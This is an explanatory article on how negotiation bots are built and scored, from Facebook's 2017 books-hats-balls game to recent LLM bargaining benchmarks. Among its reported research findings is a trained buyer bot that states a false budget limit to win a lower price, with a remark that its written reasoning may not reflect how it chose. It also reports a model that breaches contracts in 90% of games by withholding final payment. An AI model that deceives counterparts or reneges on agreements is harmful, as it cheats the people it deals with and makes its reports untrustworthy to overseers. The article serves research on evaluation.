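# Judging negotiation bots: how good their deals are, and whether their strategy shows in what they say

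## A bargaining game with hidden values, and a bot that learns by playing itself

A negotiation bot is a computer program that bargains in ordinary language with a person or another program to reach a deal. In a bargaining dialogue, two parties with partly opposed interests write to each other freely until they agree or give up. Each party has private values, meaning that it knows what every possible outcome is worth to itself but can only infer what those outcomes are worth to the other side.

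Early bots that handled sentences worked in stages. They translated each incoming message into a dialogue act, a short code for the move the message makes, such as propose(price=150). They then chose a code for their own next move and turned it into a sentence. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), working mostly at Facebook's AI research laboratory, replaced these stages with a single network. They trained it on raw conversations and the deals that ended them, then trained it further using the points it won as a reward.

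### The rules

Two players see the same pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and must divide all of it between them. Each player also sees a private list of what a book, a hat and a ball are worth to them. The researchers drew these lists at random under three constraints: the whole pool is worth exactly 10 points to each player, every kind of item is worth something to at least one player, and some items are worth something to both. The two players therefore cannot both score 10, because a player with 10 points holds every item they value, and the players value some of the same items.

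The players take turns writing until one of them marks that they have a deal. Each then separately records who gets what. If the two records match, each player scores the value of the items they receive. Both score zero if the records conflict, or if the players stop without a deal, which they may do after ten turns.

In one human conversation that Lewis and colleagues print, the pool held three books, two hats and a ball. A book was worth 1 point to the first player, a hat 3 and the ball 1. For the second player, the values were 2, 1 and 2. The first player asked for all the books and hats and offered the ball. The second wanted a book as well, the first agreed, and both recorded the same split, which gave the first player 8 points and the second 4. When Facebook announced the work, it explained how a player might infer the hidden values from talk. For example, a player who asks for the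 ball must value it highly. That inference would have been wrong about the books here, because the first player's opening request included them at 1 point each along with hats at 3.

The researchers collected 5,808 conversations through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. The conversations covered 2,236 different combinations of items and values, 252 of which were set aside for testing. Only workers in the United States with at least 5,000 earlier tasks and a 95% approval rating could take part. They earned 15 cents per conversation, plus 5 cents for a maximal score. A worker therefore earned nothing extra by pushing a 5-point deal up to 8, and a worker in a hurry had some reason to settle. This matters because the bot started out as an imitation of these workers. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024)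 later paid people 20 cents per point to play a version of the same game.

### Imitating the workers

Each conversation became two training examples, one from each player's seat. An example begins with six numbers, which give the count and the private value of each kind of item. Next comes the conversation, with markers showing which words this player wrote and which this player read, followed by the recorded deal.

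The network was recurrent, meaning that it processes text word by word and keeps a running summary. It learned to predict the next word from the six numbers and the words so far. Another part of the network predicted the deal from the finished conversation. Training reduced the sum of the two prediction errors, with the error on the deal counted at half weight.

The result is an imitation model, trained to predict what people said in recorded negotiations, with no reward for good deals. To write a message, the program samples one word at a time from the network's predictions. To record a deal, it checks every legal division of the pool (24 of them for three books, two hats and a ball) and picks the one the network gives the highest probability.

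Lewis writes in *Deal of No Deal?*, his slides for a talk on the work, that the model is limited because it has no knowledge of the task and only imitates human actions. The paper adds that an acceptance will often get a higher probability than any particular counteroffer, regardless of the points at stake, because there are few ways to accept an offer and many ways to make a counteroffer.

The network also had no other source of English, since the researchers started its word representations from scratch. The conversations average 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each, so the whole collection comes to roughly 290,000 words, about the length of three novels.

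### Practice against a frozen copy

Points enter at the next stage, self-play, in which a model negotiates with a copy of itself and the researchers adjust it according to the deals it gets. Lewis and colleagues took two copies of the imitation model. Copy A would learn and copy B stayed frozen. The copies played a game, both recorded a deal, and A received its score. For every word that A had written, the training program then computed a weight:

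R(xₜ) = γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

Here xₜ is the word at position t, T is the length of the conversation, r is A's score in this game, and μ is the running average of the scores. The discount γ was 0.95.

A word's weight is the final score minus the average, shrunk a little for each step back from the end of the conversation. If the weight is positive, the program changes the network to make that word more likely at that point in such a conversation, and if it is negative, less likely. Suppose the average is 6 and A scores 8. The last word gets a weight of 2, and a word twenty places earlier gets about 0.7. If the same game had ended without a deal, A would have scored 0 and the last word would have got −6. The program subtracts the average because scores never fall below zero, so with raw scores even a poor deal would make A's words more likely.

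It is a crude method. A greeting shares the credit for a good deal even if a later demand secured it, and a sensible offer shares the blame when the other side misrecords the terms. The researchers relied on 4,086 simulated conversations to separate the words that tend to go with good deals from those that merely appeared alongside them. Nobody wrote a rule for bargaining. Whatever rule A followed was in the network's parameters, mixed in with its grammar.

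Two precautions kept the bots' language close to human English. The researchers kept the partner frozen, because the bots' wording drifted when both copies learned. They also made one imitation update on the human conversations after every four updates from self-play. Facebook's announcement described the model as practising thousands of negotiations against itself. That is fair, but the opponent never improved, so Copy A was learning what works against a fixed imitation of a Mechanical Turk worker.

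### Trying out a message before sending it

The researchers' other method, which they called rollouts, leaves the network as it is and changes how the program picks a message. The imitation model had learned to predict both players' words, so it can continue any conversation to the end by itself, playing both parts. The program uses this to look ahead:

1. It draws 10 candidate messages from the network.
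2. For each candidate it simulates 5 endings to the conversation, including the deal.
3. It averages the points that the bot would get in those endings and sends the candidate with the best average.

The program also multiplies the points in each simulated ending by the probability that the network gives to that deal, because the two sides earn nothing if they record different deals.

Lewis and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a partner who offers the bot one book and wants everything else. In one candidate reply, the bot accepts, and both simulated endings give it one book, worth 1 point. In another, the bot refuses and demands all three hats. The partner agrees in one simulated ending, for 9 points, and offers two hats in the other, for 6. The average scores are 1 and 7.5, so the bot sends the refusal.

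The averages depend on the simulated partner, whose replies are again the network's predictions of what a worker in the recordings would have said. If real people react worse to a flat refusal than the simulated partner does, the averages are wrong and the program cannot detect the error. The researchers built versions that use rollouts with the plain imitation model and with the model trained by self-play.

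### Bots that arrive fluent

A bargaining agent in 2026 is normally a large language model, a network trained on a large amount of text and then trained further to follow instructions. It can write good English about hats or a used car without first being trained on example negotiations, so a builder can skip the imitation stage.

Often the builder writes a prompt instead of training the bot. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, set up ten models this way, among them GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The prompt gave each agent its private values and told it to maximise its own gains, and two copies of the same model then bargained. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a marketplace in which Claude agents traded on behalf of the company's employees, Claude interviewed each participant about items, prices and negotiating style, and the answers shaped a custom prompt for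 that person's agent. None of these agents had been trained on the results of their deals. The way they bargain comes from the prompt and their general training. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, argue that pre-training rewards fluency and agreeableness, which is not what a bargainer needs.

Liao and colleagues did train their model, GPT-3.5. They had two copies play 500 games of dividing books, hats and balls, trained the model on the conversations that scored above average, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. Both players improved together, unlike in 2017. The researchers discarded below-average games, whereas the 2017 formula would have made the words in them less likely. They also varied the reward, which was a player's own points plus λ times the partner's. Setting λ = 0 gives the original game, λ =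 1 a fully cooperative one, and λ = −1 a pure contest.

The nearest thing to the 2017 recipe today comes from Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, who trained sellers from the Gemma 4 family of models to bargain over contracts with seven to ten terms. The parts line up closely with the older ones:

- The partner is frozen, though it is a different and already capable model (GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4-mini) and not a copy of the seller.
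- The reward is the seller's own value from the deal on a scale from 0 to 1, or −0.3 if there is no deal, less small penalties for malformed turns and for dragging things out.
- Where Lewis and colleagues subtracted a running average, the training program compares each conversation's reward with those of other conversations in the same group.
- A penalty for moving away from the starting model's word probabilities replaces the interleaved imitation updates.

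Bergemann and colleagues keep an imitation stage, but they train on transcripts of models bargaining with each other, then use reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent. In free conversation, it can be unclear whether a price is a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market, so their agents make offers through one formal command and send messages through another. A program can then read exactly what each side has committed to.

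### What the bot does, what it is after, and what it leaves on the record

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer that produces reasoning, a spoken line and a formal move on each turn. The system removes the reasoning before the seller sees the turn. In their sample turn, the buyer has a budget of $50 and the seller is asking $40. The buyer reasons that $40 is already within budget and decides to counter at $35 to gain more. It then tells the seller it can only do $35 and makes a formal bid of $35.

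The transcript records the messages and offers, so it contains the buyer's spoken line and bid but not the budget or the reasoning. The message's intent, meaning the result it is meant to bring about, is a price below $40. The spoken line is false because the buyer could pay $50, but a buyer with exactly $35 to spend could have sent the same words truthfully and left the same transcript.

The strategy is the rule that determines the bot's next message or offer, given its private values and the conversation so far. A single turn shows very little about it. With a $50 budget and a $40 asking price, a bot that always bids 70% of its budget and a bot that always bids $5 under the asking price would both bid $35. If the budget drops to $45 and the asking price stays the same, the first bot bids $31.50 and the second still bids $35.

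Liu and colleagues write that their format makes the agent's intent verifiable. That is true of the bid, which a program can parse. But the reasoning block is more text from the same network, and whether it describes the process that actually picked $35 needs to be tested. The training reward also didn't depend on whether the spoken line was true. It was the share of the gap between the buyer's budget and the seller's cost that the buyer kept. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, buying at $35 earns 0.75 and buying at $40 earns 0.5.

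An evaluator of any of these bots has to judge whether the deal was good and work out what the bot was doing when it wrote a particular message. The private values and the final terms are enough to judge the deal, once somebody has decided what "good" should mean. But the score doesn't show what the bot was doing, because a bot can earn the same 8 points by fairly trading books for hats or by pretending to be interested in books.

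## Scoring a deal when both sides' values are known

After a game, an evaluator who knows both sides' private values can add up each side's score. Judging whether a score is good is harder, because seven points out of ten may be the best the two sides could have managed, or the bot may have missed a better deal that its partner would have welcomed.

### Points, and games without a deal

The most obvious measure is the bot's own average score. Lewis and colleagues reported it twice, once over all games, with a failed negotiation counting as 0, and once over only the games that ended in a deal. The agreement rate, which is the share of negotiations that end in a deal, connects the two:

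average over all games = agreement rate × average over agreed games

Suppose one bot averages 8 points per deal but closes only 60% of its games, while another averages 6.5 and closes 80%. The first bot scores higher on games that end in a deal, but if failed games count as zero, the second scores higher over all games, averaging 5.2 points to the first's 4.8. The ranking of the 2017 bots changes in the same way when failed deals are counted.

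An average over agreed games overstates how well a bot does if it refuses many deals. A bot that rejects everything below 9 points will average at least 9, however few deals it makes. The average over all games is closer to what the bot earns, though it doesn't distinguish a bot that always gets 5 points from one that gets 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The agreement rate is the easiest of the three measures to inflate, because a bot can close nearly every game by accepting whatever its partner proposes.

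### A deal over books and hats

None of these averages reflects the deals the two sides passed over. The evaluator has to list those deals to see them, which is easy in a game this small.

Lewis and colleagues give one conversation as an example of their bot compromising. The bot and a person had to divide three books, three hats and a ball. For the person, a book was worth 2 points, and a hat or the ball was worth 1. For the bot, a hat was worth 2, and a book or the ball was worth 1. The person began by asking for all the books and hats, and the bot replied that it would take them itself. The person then insisted on the books and at least one other item. The bot offered one book and the ball. The person proposed taking all the books and leaving the rest, and the bot accepted. The bot scored 7 points and the person scored 6.

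The books can go four ways (the bot gets none, one, two or three), the hats four ways and the ball two, which makes 32 possible splits. If the bot gets b books, h hats and l balls, the scores are:

bot = b + 2h + l

person = 10 − 2b − h − l

A deal is Pareto-optimal if neither party can do better without the other doing worse. Eight of the 32 splits are Pareto-optimal, including the actual deal. Their scores, with the bot's first, are (10, 0), (9, 2), (8, 4), (7, 6), (6, 7), (4, 8), (2, 9) and (0, 10). The table compares the actual deal with some of the alternatives.

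| What the bot gets | Bot | Person | Joint value | Product | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hats and the ball (the actual deal) | 7 | 6 | 13 | 42 | yes |
| 3 hats | 6 | 7 | 13 | 42 | yes |
| 1 book, 3 hats and the ball | 8 | 4 | 12 | 32 | yes |
| 2 books and 3 hats (the bot's earlier offer) | 8 | 3 | 11 | 24 | no |
| 1 book, 2 hats and the ball | 6 | 5 | 11 | 30 | no |
| everything | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | yes |

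The (6, 5) split looks fair because each side gets some of what it likes best and the scores are nearly equal. Both sides would still gain if the bot then swapped its book for the person's hat. Each would give up 1 point and gain 2, making the scores (7, 6).

The bot's last offer was wasteful too. The bot could have given the person a second book in exchange for the ball, which would have kept its own score at 8 and raised the person's from 3 to 4. The person, who couldn't see the bot's values, made the proposal that brought the deal up to 13 points. A good final score therefore doesn't show that the bot found the good deal.

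### Four ways to grade the split

Lewis and colleagues reported the percentage of agreed deals that were Pareto-optimal, which was 76.9% for the workers whose conversations they collected. Researchers have long used this measure to study human bargaining. *An evaluation of dependent variables in experimental negotiation studies* (Tripp and Sondak, 1992) examined it alongside the rate of impasse. Pareto-optimality is a blunt yes-or-no test. A split that gives the bot everything passes, but the (6, 5) split fails, and so does the one in which the bot takes all the books and the person takes the rest, for scores of 3 and 4.

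Joint value, the sum of what a deal is worth to both parties, does separate those two failures, at 11 points and 7. Since games differ in how much there is to gain, an evaluator usually divides by the best joint value that the game allows. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, do this with surplus, which is what a party gains over and above its reservation value, meaning the worst deal it would still accept rather than walk away:

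efficiency = (surplus₁ + surplus₂) / largest possible total surplus

In the hats game walking away scores zero, so surplus and score are the same. The actual deal has an efficiency of 100% and the (6, 5) split 85%. Even the worst of the 32 splits gets 54%, and splits drawn at random would average 77%, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds. Zhu and colleagues report average efficiencies from a job-offer exercise with several terms to settle: 87.4% for pairs of business students, 96.0% for two copies of GPT-5, and 80.0% for two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. These figures rank the bargainers, but a reader can't tell how hard 80% was to reach unless they also know what careless bargaining would have scored.

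Adding two people's points also assumes a point is worth the same to both. The rules of the hats game impose this by making the full set of items worth 10 points to each player. If the bot's points counted double, giving it every item would score 20, which would tie for the best joint value.

The Nash product avoids the problem. The mathematician John Nash described a bargaining problem by the set of outcomes open to the parties and the point they fall back on if they disagree. His solution is the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over that point:

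(score₁ − walk-away value₁) × (score₂ − walk-away value₂)

Doubling the bot's points doubles every product, so the order of the deals doesn't change. The product is zero whenever one side gains nothing, so the split that gives the bot everything comes last. The highest product in the hats game is 42, which (7, 6) and (6, 7) share. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that theorists usually assume a closed and convex set of outcomes to guarantee a single solution. That assumption fails when items such as balls can't be divided. The product also reflects a view of fairness that someone who cares only about the total, or only about one side, has no reason to share.

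Some researchers measure how far a deal lies from Nash's solution. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) uses the straight-line distance on a graph of both parties' scores. This can give odd rankings. If Nash's solution is (7, 6), the (6, 5) split is 1.4 points away and (8, 4) is 2.2 points away. The (6, 5) split therefore ranks higher, even though it has a lower joint value and a lower product, and both sides would do better with (7, 6).

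### When only the price is open

Most of the recent tests use a simpler game in which a buyer and a seller settle a price. The buyer's reservation value is the most it will pay, and the seller's is the least it will take. The buyer's share of the surplus, which Liu and colleagues used as a training reward, is then:

(buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

Suppose a buyer will pay at most $50 and a seller will accept at least $30. Any price in between creates a total surplus of $20. The buyer's share is $50 minus the price, and the seller gets the rest. All of these prices are Pareto-optimal, so measures of joint value only show whether the two sides made a deal. The Nash product, which multiplies the two sides' gains, is highest at $40, where each side gets half the surplus.

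A share is a ratio, so half of a $1 surplus counts as much in an average as half of a $1,000 surplus. It can also be below 0% or above 100%. At a price of $55, the buyer's share is −25%, and rounding that up to zero hides the buyer's loss. If the seller's limit is above the buyer's, there is no surplus to divide and the right result is no deal. An agreement rate that includes such games counts mistaken deals as successes.

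Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built a test called TERMS-Bench that separates these cases. Their agents bargained against a program whose price limit, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) were hidden from them but visible to the evaluator. On each turn the program first decides whether to accept. It never accepts a price beyond its limit, and within the limit it is more likely to accept if the offer is good, its urgency is high or the deadline is near. If it doesn't accept, it usually moves part of the way from its last price towards its limit, though after several rounds it may end the negotiation if the offer is still unacceptable. A language model puts the program's move into words only after the program has chosen it.

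Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 games, some as buyer and some as seller. In a third of the games no price could suit both sides. Zhang and colleagues also ran simple rules, one of which gave up 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer. Here are some of the results from the games in which a deal was possible:

| Agent | Deals closed | Share of surplus per deal | Share over all such games | Error in beliefs |
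|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.6% | 60.1% | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 0.251 |
| Rule: give up 30% each time | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% | none |

The agreement rate is nearly useless here. Every agent except GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, closed at least 95% of the possible deals, and a one-line rule did as well as the best agent. The agents differed much more in the share they took. GLM-5.1 took the most per deal and Claude Opus 4.6 took the most overall, although the overall gap between them is within the margin of error.

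In the games where no deal was possible, agents almost never reached a false agreement. But GLM-5.1 committed what Zhang and colleagues call a critical violation, such as offering a price worse than its own limit, in 1.3% of its games.

Zhang and colleagues also used the hidden state to look for causes. Some versions of the program used wording that reflected its stance, while matching versions stayed noncommittal. All 13 agents did worse with the more revealing partner, by between 0.9 and 6.3 percentage points of surplus, although one would expect them to do better. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to friendly wording leading the agents to concede too much and pressing wording making their play brittle. The effect shrank for all 11 models they retested with price data for real Amazon products.

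Each agent also had to state its beliefs about the program's limit, urgency and stance. The last column of the table averages the errors in those three estimates. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs but only a middling share of the surplus. For the stronger models, the error stayed flat or rose as the conversation went on.

Zhang and colleagues then computed an oracle, the best way to play for someone who knows the program's rules but must infer its hidden state, and tested why the agents fell short of it. They replayed games after giving the agent the best estimate of the hidden state that the evidence allowed, and again after giving it the true state. Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1% of the gap with the estimate, but did better than the oracle with the true state. GPT-4o-mini hardly improved with either, so its problem was acting on what it knew. This is good evidence about how the agents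 respond to information, but weaker evidence about what they believed, since the beliefs are what each agent wrote down when asked.

Differences in share add up to large differences in profit. When Zhang and colleagues turned the game into buying stock for resale, Claude Opus 4.6 made $68,592 over 192 scenarios and the best simple rule made $48,776. The weaker agents all had profit margins close to 26% on closed deals, but the profit they missed across all feasible scenarios differed by tens of percentage points. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test in which agents run an online business, ranks their negotiating by surplus per closed deal. The top-ranked agents are also the ones that sometimes hold out until talks collapse, so this measure, which excludes failed talks, favours them.

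### Quantity, payment and the cost of delay

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used a richer bargaining problem in which one term of the contract creates value and another divides it. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40, and the seller thinks each equally likely. They negotiate a quantity q and a total payment T. If D is the demand that turns up, the profits are:

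buyer = 60 × expected value of min(D, q) − T

seller = T − 30q

T cancels out when the two profits are added, so joint profit depends only on the quantity, q. It is highest when q equals average demand. If demand follows a bell curve with the study's standard deviation of 10, that maximum is about $2,161 with a high-demand buyer and $961 with a low-demand one. A seller who doesn't know which buyer it faces might propose 60 units, midway between the two averages. That order would produce about 83% of the maximum joint profit with high demand, but only 62% with low demand. Models making the first offer as sellers proposed 60.5 units on average.

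Liang and Xu compared the models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and uses the rules of probability to update those beliefs from the other's offers. If the buyer goes first, its offer reveals its demand and the two sides agree in round one. If the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer and they agree in round two. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average.

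Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained against copies of themselves in the main experiment. They reached agreement in 98.9% of games and captured 95.4% of the best joint profit, so they did very well by the measures discussed so far. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, and the game discounts later deals. Each side's profit from a deal in round t is multiplied by δ^(t−1), where δ is that side's discount factor. A deal in round three keeps 81% of its value when δ = 0.9, but only 16% when δ = 0.4, the lowest setting in the study.

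After discounting, the models captured 66.2% of the best joint profit, compared with 96.4% at equilibrium. Discounting also changed the ranking of models. Before discounting, the providers' flagship models captured 98.9% and their oldest and weakest models 91.0%, but afterward both groups captured about 65%. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max fell from 98.7% to 50.8% because it took the most rounds.

How much this matters depends on whether extra rounds really reduce a deal's value. Two programs can exchange ten offers in a minute, and Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test. When they removed discounting from the prompt and the payoffs, the models took even longer, 4.02 rounds against 3.39 in the matching games with discounting, and efficiency did not detectably change. The discounted figure is more useful to a buyer who needs a human to approve each offer. Otherwise, the undiscounted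 figure is probably more accurate.

Neither figure shows whether both sides gained. A contract can have the ideal quantity but a payment so high that the buyer loses money. Every agent's prompt included an instruction to reject contracts that would lose it money, yet in 19.2% of the games between the weakest models, one side accepted such a contract. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagships. Most of the losers were buyers. A buyer has to work out expected sales to tell whether a payment is too high, while a seller only has to compare the payment with its costs.

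The equilibrium also predicts how the surplus is divided, and the models divided it much more evenly. When the buyer was patient (δ = 0.9) and the seller was not (0.4), the buyer's share was about 91% in equilibrium and 70.9% among the models. With the patience reversed, it was about 13% in equilibrium and 40.2% among the models. Judged against the equilibrium, the patient side's agent failed to use its advantage, but someone who prefers even splits would consider the same result an improvement.

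### Good for the principal or good for the market

An agent's principal is the person or firm it bargains for. A principal wants the agent to gain as much value as possible, counting failed deals and any value lost to delay. A market designer has to care about both sides, so they will usually want a large joint value and few missed deals, and may not mind much which side gets more.

Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini and found that these mixed pairs created as much joint profit as pairs of identical models. But the seller's average profit was 37% higher when GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini ($931) than when GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2 ($680). The difference would matter to a seller choosing an agent, but little to a market designer concerned with joint profit.

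Liao and colleagues trained with a reward equal to a player's own points plus the partner's points multiplied by a weight, λ. In the hats game, the bot does best by taking everything if λ is below one half, while the best split is (7, 6) if λ is between one half and one. A trainer who sets λ even slightly below one half would therefore be aiming for a deal in which the partner gets nothing.

In separate experiments, Zhu and colleagues score joint value when a model bargains with a copy of itself, and the model's own share when it faces a different model. The separation makes sense, because a larger share for one copy leaves a smaller share for the other. In Liang and Xu's games between copies of Qwen3-Max, the buyer took 91.4% of the surplus. Much of that success probably came from weak selling, because Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller against the other providers' flagships.

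A principal's real costs can also differ from the ones in the agent's instructions. Liang and Xu kept a buyer's true discount factor at 0.9 and varied the one given to its agent. For five of the nine models, an agent told it was less patient earned more on average. GPT-4o-mini gained 278 points of profit when its prompt gave 0.7. Liang and Xu picked the best setting from the same games in which they measured the gains, so the gains may be overstated. The evaluator should still score the result with the principal's true discount factor, since the one in the prompt is just a setting.

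The best joint value may be more than bargainers could reasonably have achieved. In the hats game, neither player could have worked it out, because neither knew the other's values. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, note that self-interested bargainers with private information generally can't reach Pareto-optimal deals, because each has a reason to withhold information. They therefore compared agents' multi-week supply contracts with the best contracts that fully honest parties could write, and with those reached by a simple program that keeps its information private and lowers its demands as the deadline approaches.

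When prices and deliveries were predictable, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol made some contracts as good as the honest ideal. When prices and deliveries were highly uncertain, the models did much worse than even the simple program. This is a more serious failure than falling short of the ideal, because the program had no access to the other side's private information either. Across all conditions, the models reached agreement in 98.1% of negotiations, and 15.1% of their contracts left at least one party worse off than no deal.

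All of the scores above assume that the parties carry out what they agreed. Sajja and colleagues also tested whether the models would do so, using 180 ready-made contracts that the models could break. The models were told simply to maximise their own utility. As a customer dealing with a supplier that complied, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once the goods had arrived. It earned 366 points on average, compared with 344 for a program that complied as long as the supplier did. Instructing the models not to break contracts first, or reminding them that the parties would deal with each other again, made breaches much rarer and removed most of the customers' extra earnings.

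## Choosing whom the bot bargains with

A bot's bargaining score can change greatly with its opponent. Liu and colleagues tested their trained buyer against the same seller model under different instructions. A reward of 1 means that the buyer kept the whole surplus. The buyer's reward averaged 0.77 when the seller had neutral instructions, 0.70 when the seller begged, 0.50 when it hurled insults and 0.12 when it refused nearly everything. The buyer was the same network throughout, so each score is hard to interpret without knowing which seller it faced.

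### The 2017 bots against a model and against people

Lewis and colleagues ran each of their four bots against the imitation model and then against people on Mechanical Turk. Each pair of scores below gives the bot's points first and its partner's second.

| Bot | Imitation model: all games | Deals closed | People: all games | People: agreed games | Deals closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 76.5% |
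| Self-play | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 72.1% |
| Self-play and rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 57.2% |

The bot with both self-play training and rollouts is easily the best against the imitation model. It also scored the most against people when they reached a deal, averaging 8.0 points. But it reached a deal in only 57.2% of those games, so it averaged about 4.6 points over all of them. The plain imitation model averaged 6.2 points per deal and reached one in 76.5% of its games, or about 4.7 points overall. That difference is too small to rank the two bots, but self-play training and rollouts together clearly gained no extra points against people.

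Lewis and colleagues point out that the strongest bot outscored its human partners. It won 4.6 to 4.2, while the imitation model lost 4.7 to 5.8. But the strongest bot's principal did no better than the imitation model's, and its human partners did much worse than the imitation model's partners. The strongest bot also had the highest percentage of Pareto-optimal deals with people (82.4%), though that figure excludes failed games.

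Self-play raised scores against a machine but lowered them against people. It added 1.7 points to the imitation model's score in the machine test and cut 0.4 from its score in the human test. When the model also used rollouts, self-play added 1.0 point against the machine and cut 0.6 against people. The bot that scored highest against people used rollouts without self-play.

The cause was that people walked away. The trained bots tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, and people often preferred zero points to giving in. The imitation model rarely walked away because it had learned from recordings in which 80% of conversations ended in a deal, so a bot that kept asking would usually get it to agree. Rollouts simulated the same partner, so they also underestimated how often people would walk away.

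The human testers may also have been unusually willing to leave without a deal. If Lewis and colleagues paid them like the workers in the recorded negotiations, failing to agree cost them at most a 5-cent bonus.

### Why practice against a copy works in chess

Self-play's reputation comes from games such as chess, Go and poker. The two-player versions of these games are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Suppose two copies of a bot train until neither can do better by changing only its own play, which is called a Nash equilibrium. Copy B's play then earns B the most it can get against copy A and, because the game is zero-sum, leaves A with the least. Copy A has therefore already faced the worst opponent for its way of playing, so no other opponent can leave it with a worse result.

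Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) state in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game consists of minimax strategies, which make a player's worst case as good as possible. If self-play converges in such a game, it converges to an equilibrium, so no opponent can exploit the resulting strategy.

The argument fails in bargaining because the reply that is best for B need not be the worst for A. In a simple bargaining game, two players each demand some of 10 points. They get what they asked for if the demands add up to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. Demands of 7 and 3 are an equilibrium, and so are demands of 5 and 5, since in both cases a player who asked for more would get nothing. A bot that has settled on 7 against a copy that has settled on 3 scores well in training, but when it meets a person who asks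 for 5, both get nothing.

Haggling over a price has the same structure. Each dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses, but both lose if they fail to agree, so the game as a whole isn't zero-sum.

Lerer and Peysakhovich demonstrated the problem with ten simulated drivers on a grid. Separate training runs settled on different sides of the road. Drivers did well with their training partners but worse with drivers from a run that had settled on the other side. When training included a few observations of the drivers they would later meet, they usually learned to drive on the same side as those drivers.

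In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write that self-play doesn't guarantee good play with people in games that involve cooperation, even with infinite computation and memory. Language is their clearest example, because two programs that learn from scratch by playing each other have no reason to end up speaking English.

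They also describe DORA, a program that learned the board game Diplomacy by playing against itself, without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game, where seven players must cooperate as well as compete, it did very well with copies of itself and poorly with humanlike players.

Bakhtin and colleagues' own program kept a model of human play as an anchor. While planning, it maximised roughly this quantity:

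expected score − λ × distance from the human model's choices

The program plays more like a human when λ is large and gives more weight to scoring points when λ is small. It drew λ from a range of values when predicting the other players and used a low value for its own moves. In 200 games, each with one bot and six people, two versions of the program had the best average scores of anyone who played more than two games. Players in this form of Diplomacy can't talk, so the result doesn't show that the method would keep a bot's language close to human usage.

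### A partner that says no

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, blamed the 2017 result on the agreeable training partner and tried other partners. In one conversation they print, the imitation model gives up a hat that is worth 7 points to it and accepts two books that are worth nothing to it.

They kept the game and the type of network and trained six bots, one for each combination of two rewards and three frozen partners. The selfish reward was the bot's own points, and the fair reward subtracted from that three quarters of the gap between the two players' scores. One partner was the imitation model, and the other two were bots that had already trained against it, one with the selfish reward and one with the fair reward. A conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure. Each finished bot then played about 100 people.

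With the selfish reward, 19.8% of the human games ended without a deal when the bot had the imitation partner, as in the 2017 recipe, and 9.7% when it had the selfish partner. This is probably because the selfish partner held out, so the bot could score only by giving something up. The people playing against the bot averaged 6.18 points with the selfish partner's version, up from 4.70. The bot's own average rose from 5.58 to 5.90, which is within the noise.

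A selfish bot that trained with the fair partner did worst of the six, failing in 24.4% of its games. The fair-reward bots failed in only 5% or 6% of games whichever partner they trained with, and earned about as much for themselves as the best selfish bot. The choice of partner therefore mattered most for bots rewarded only for their own results.

Giving the bot a stubborn partner is only a partial solution. When Chawla and colleagues paired two copies of the 2017-style bot, both kept asking for what they wanted until the game reached its limit. Training one bot against a changing set of partners should teach it to tell them apart, but this training was unstable.

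### Language models that practise on themselves

Liao and colleagues returned to plain self-play with GPT-3.5 and got a much better result with people. Over ten rounds of 500 games, the average score in the original game rose from 0.4 to 5.8 when the model played itself and from 0.8 to 4.9 when it played people.

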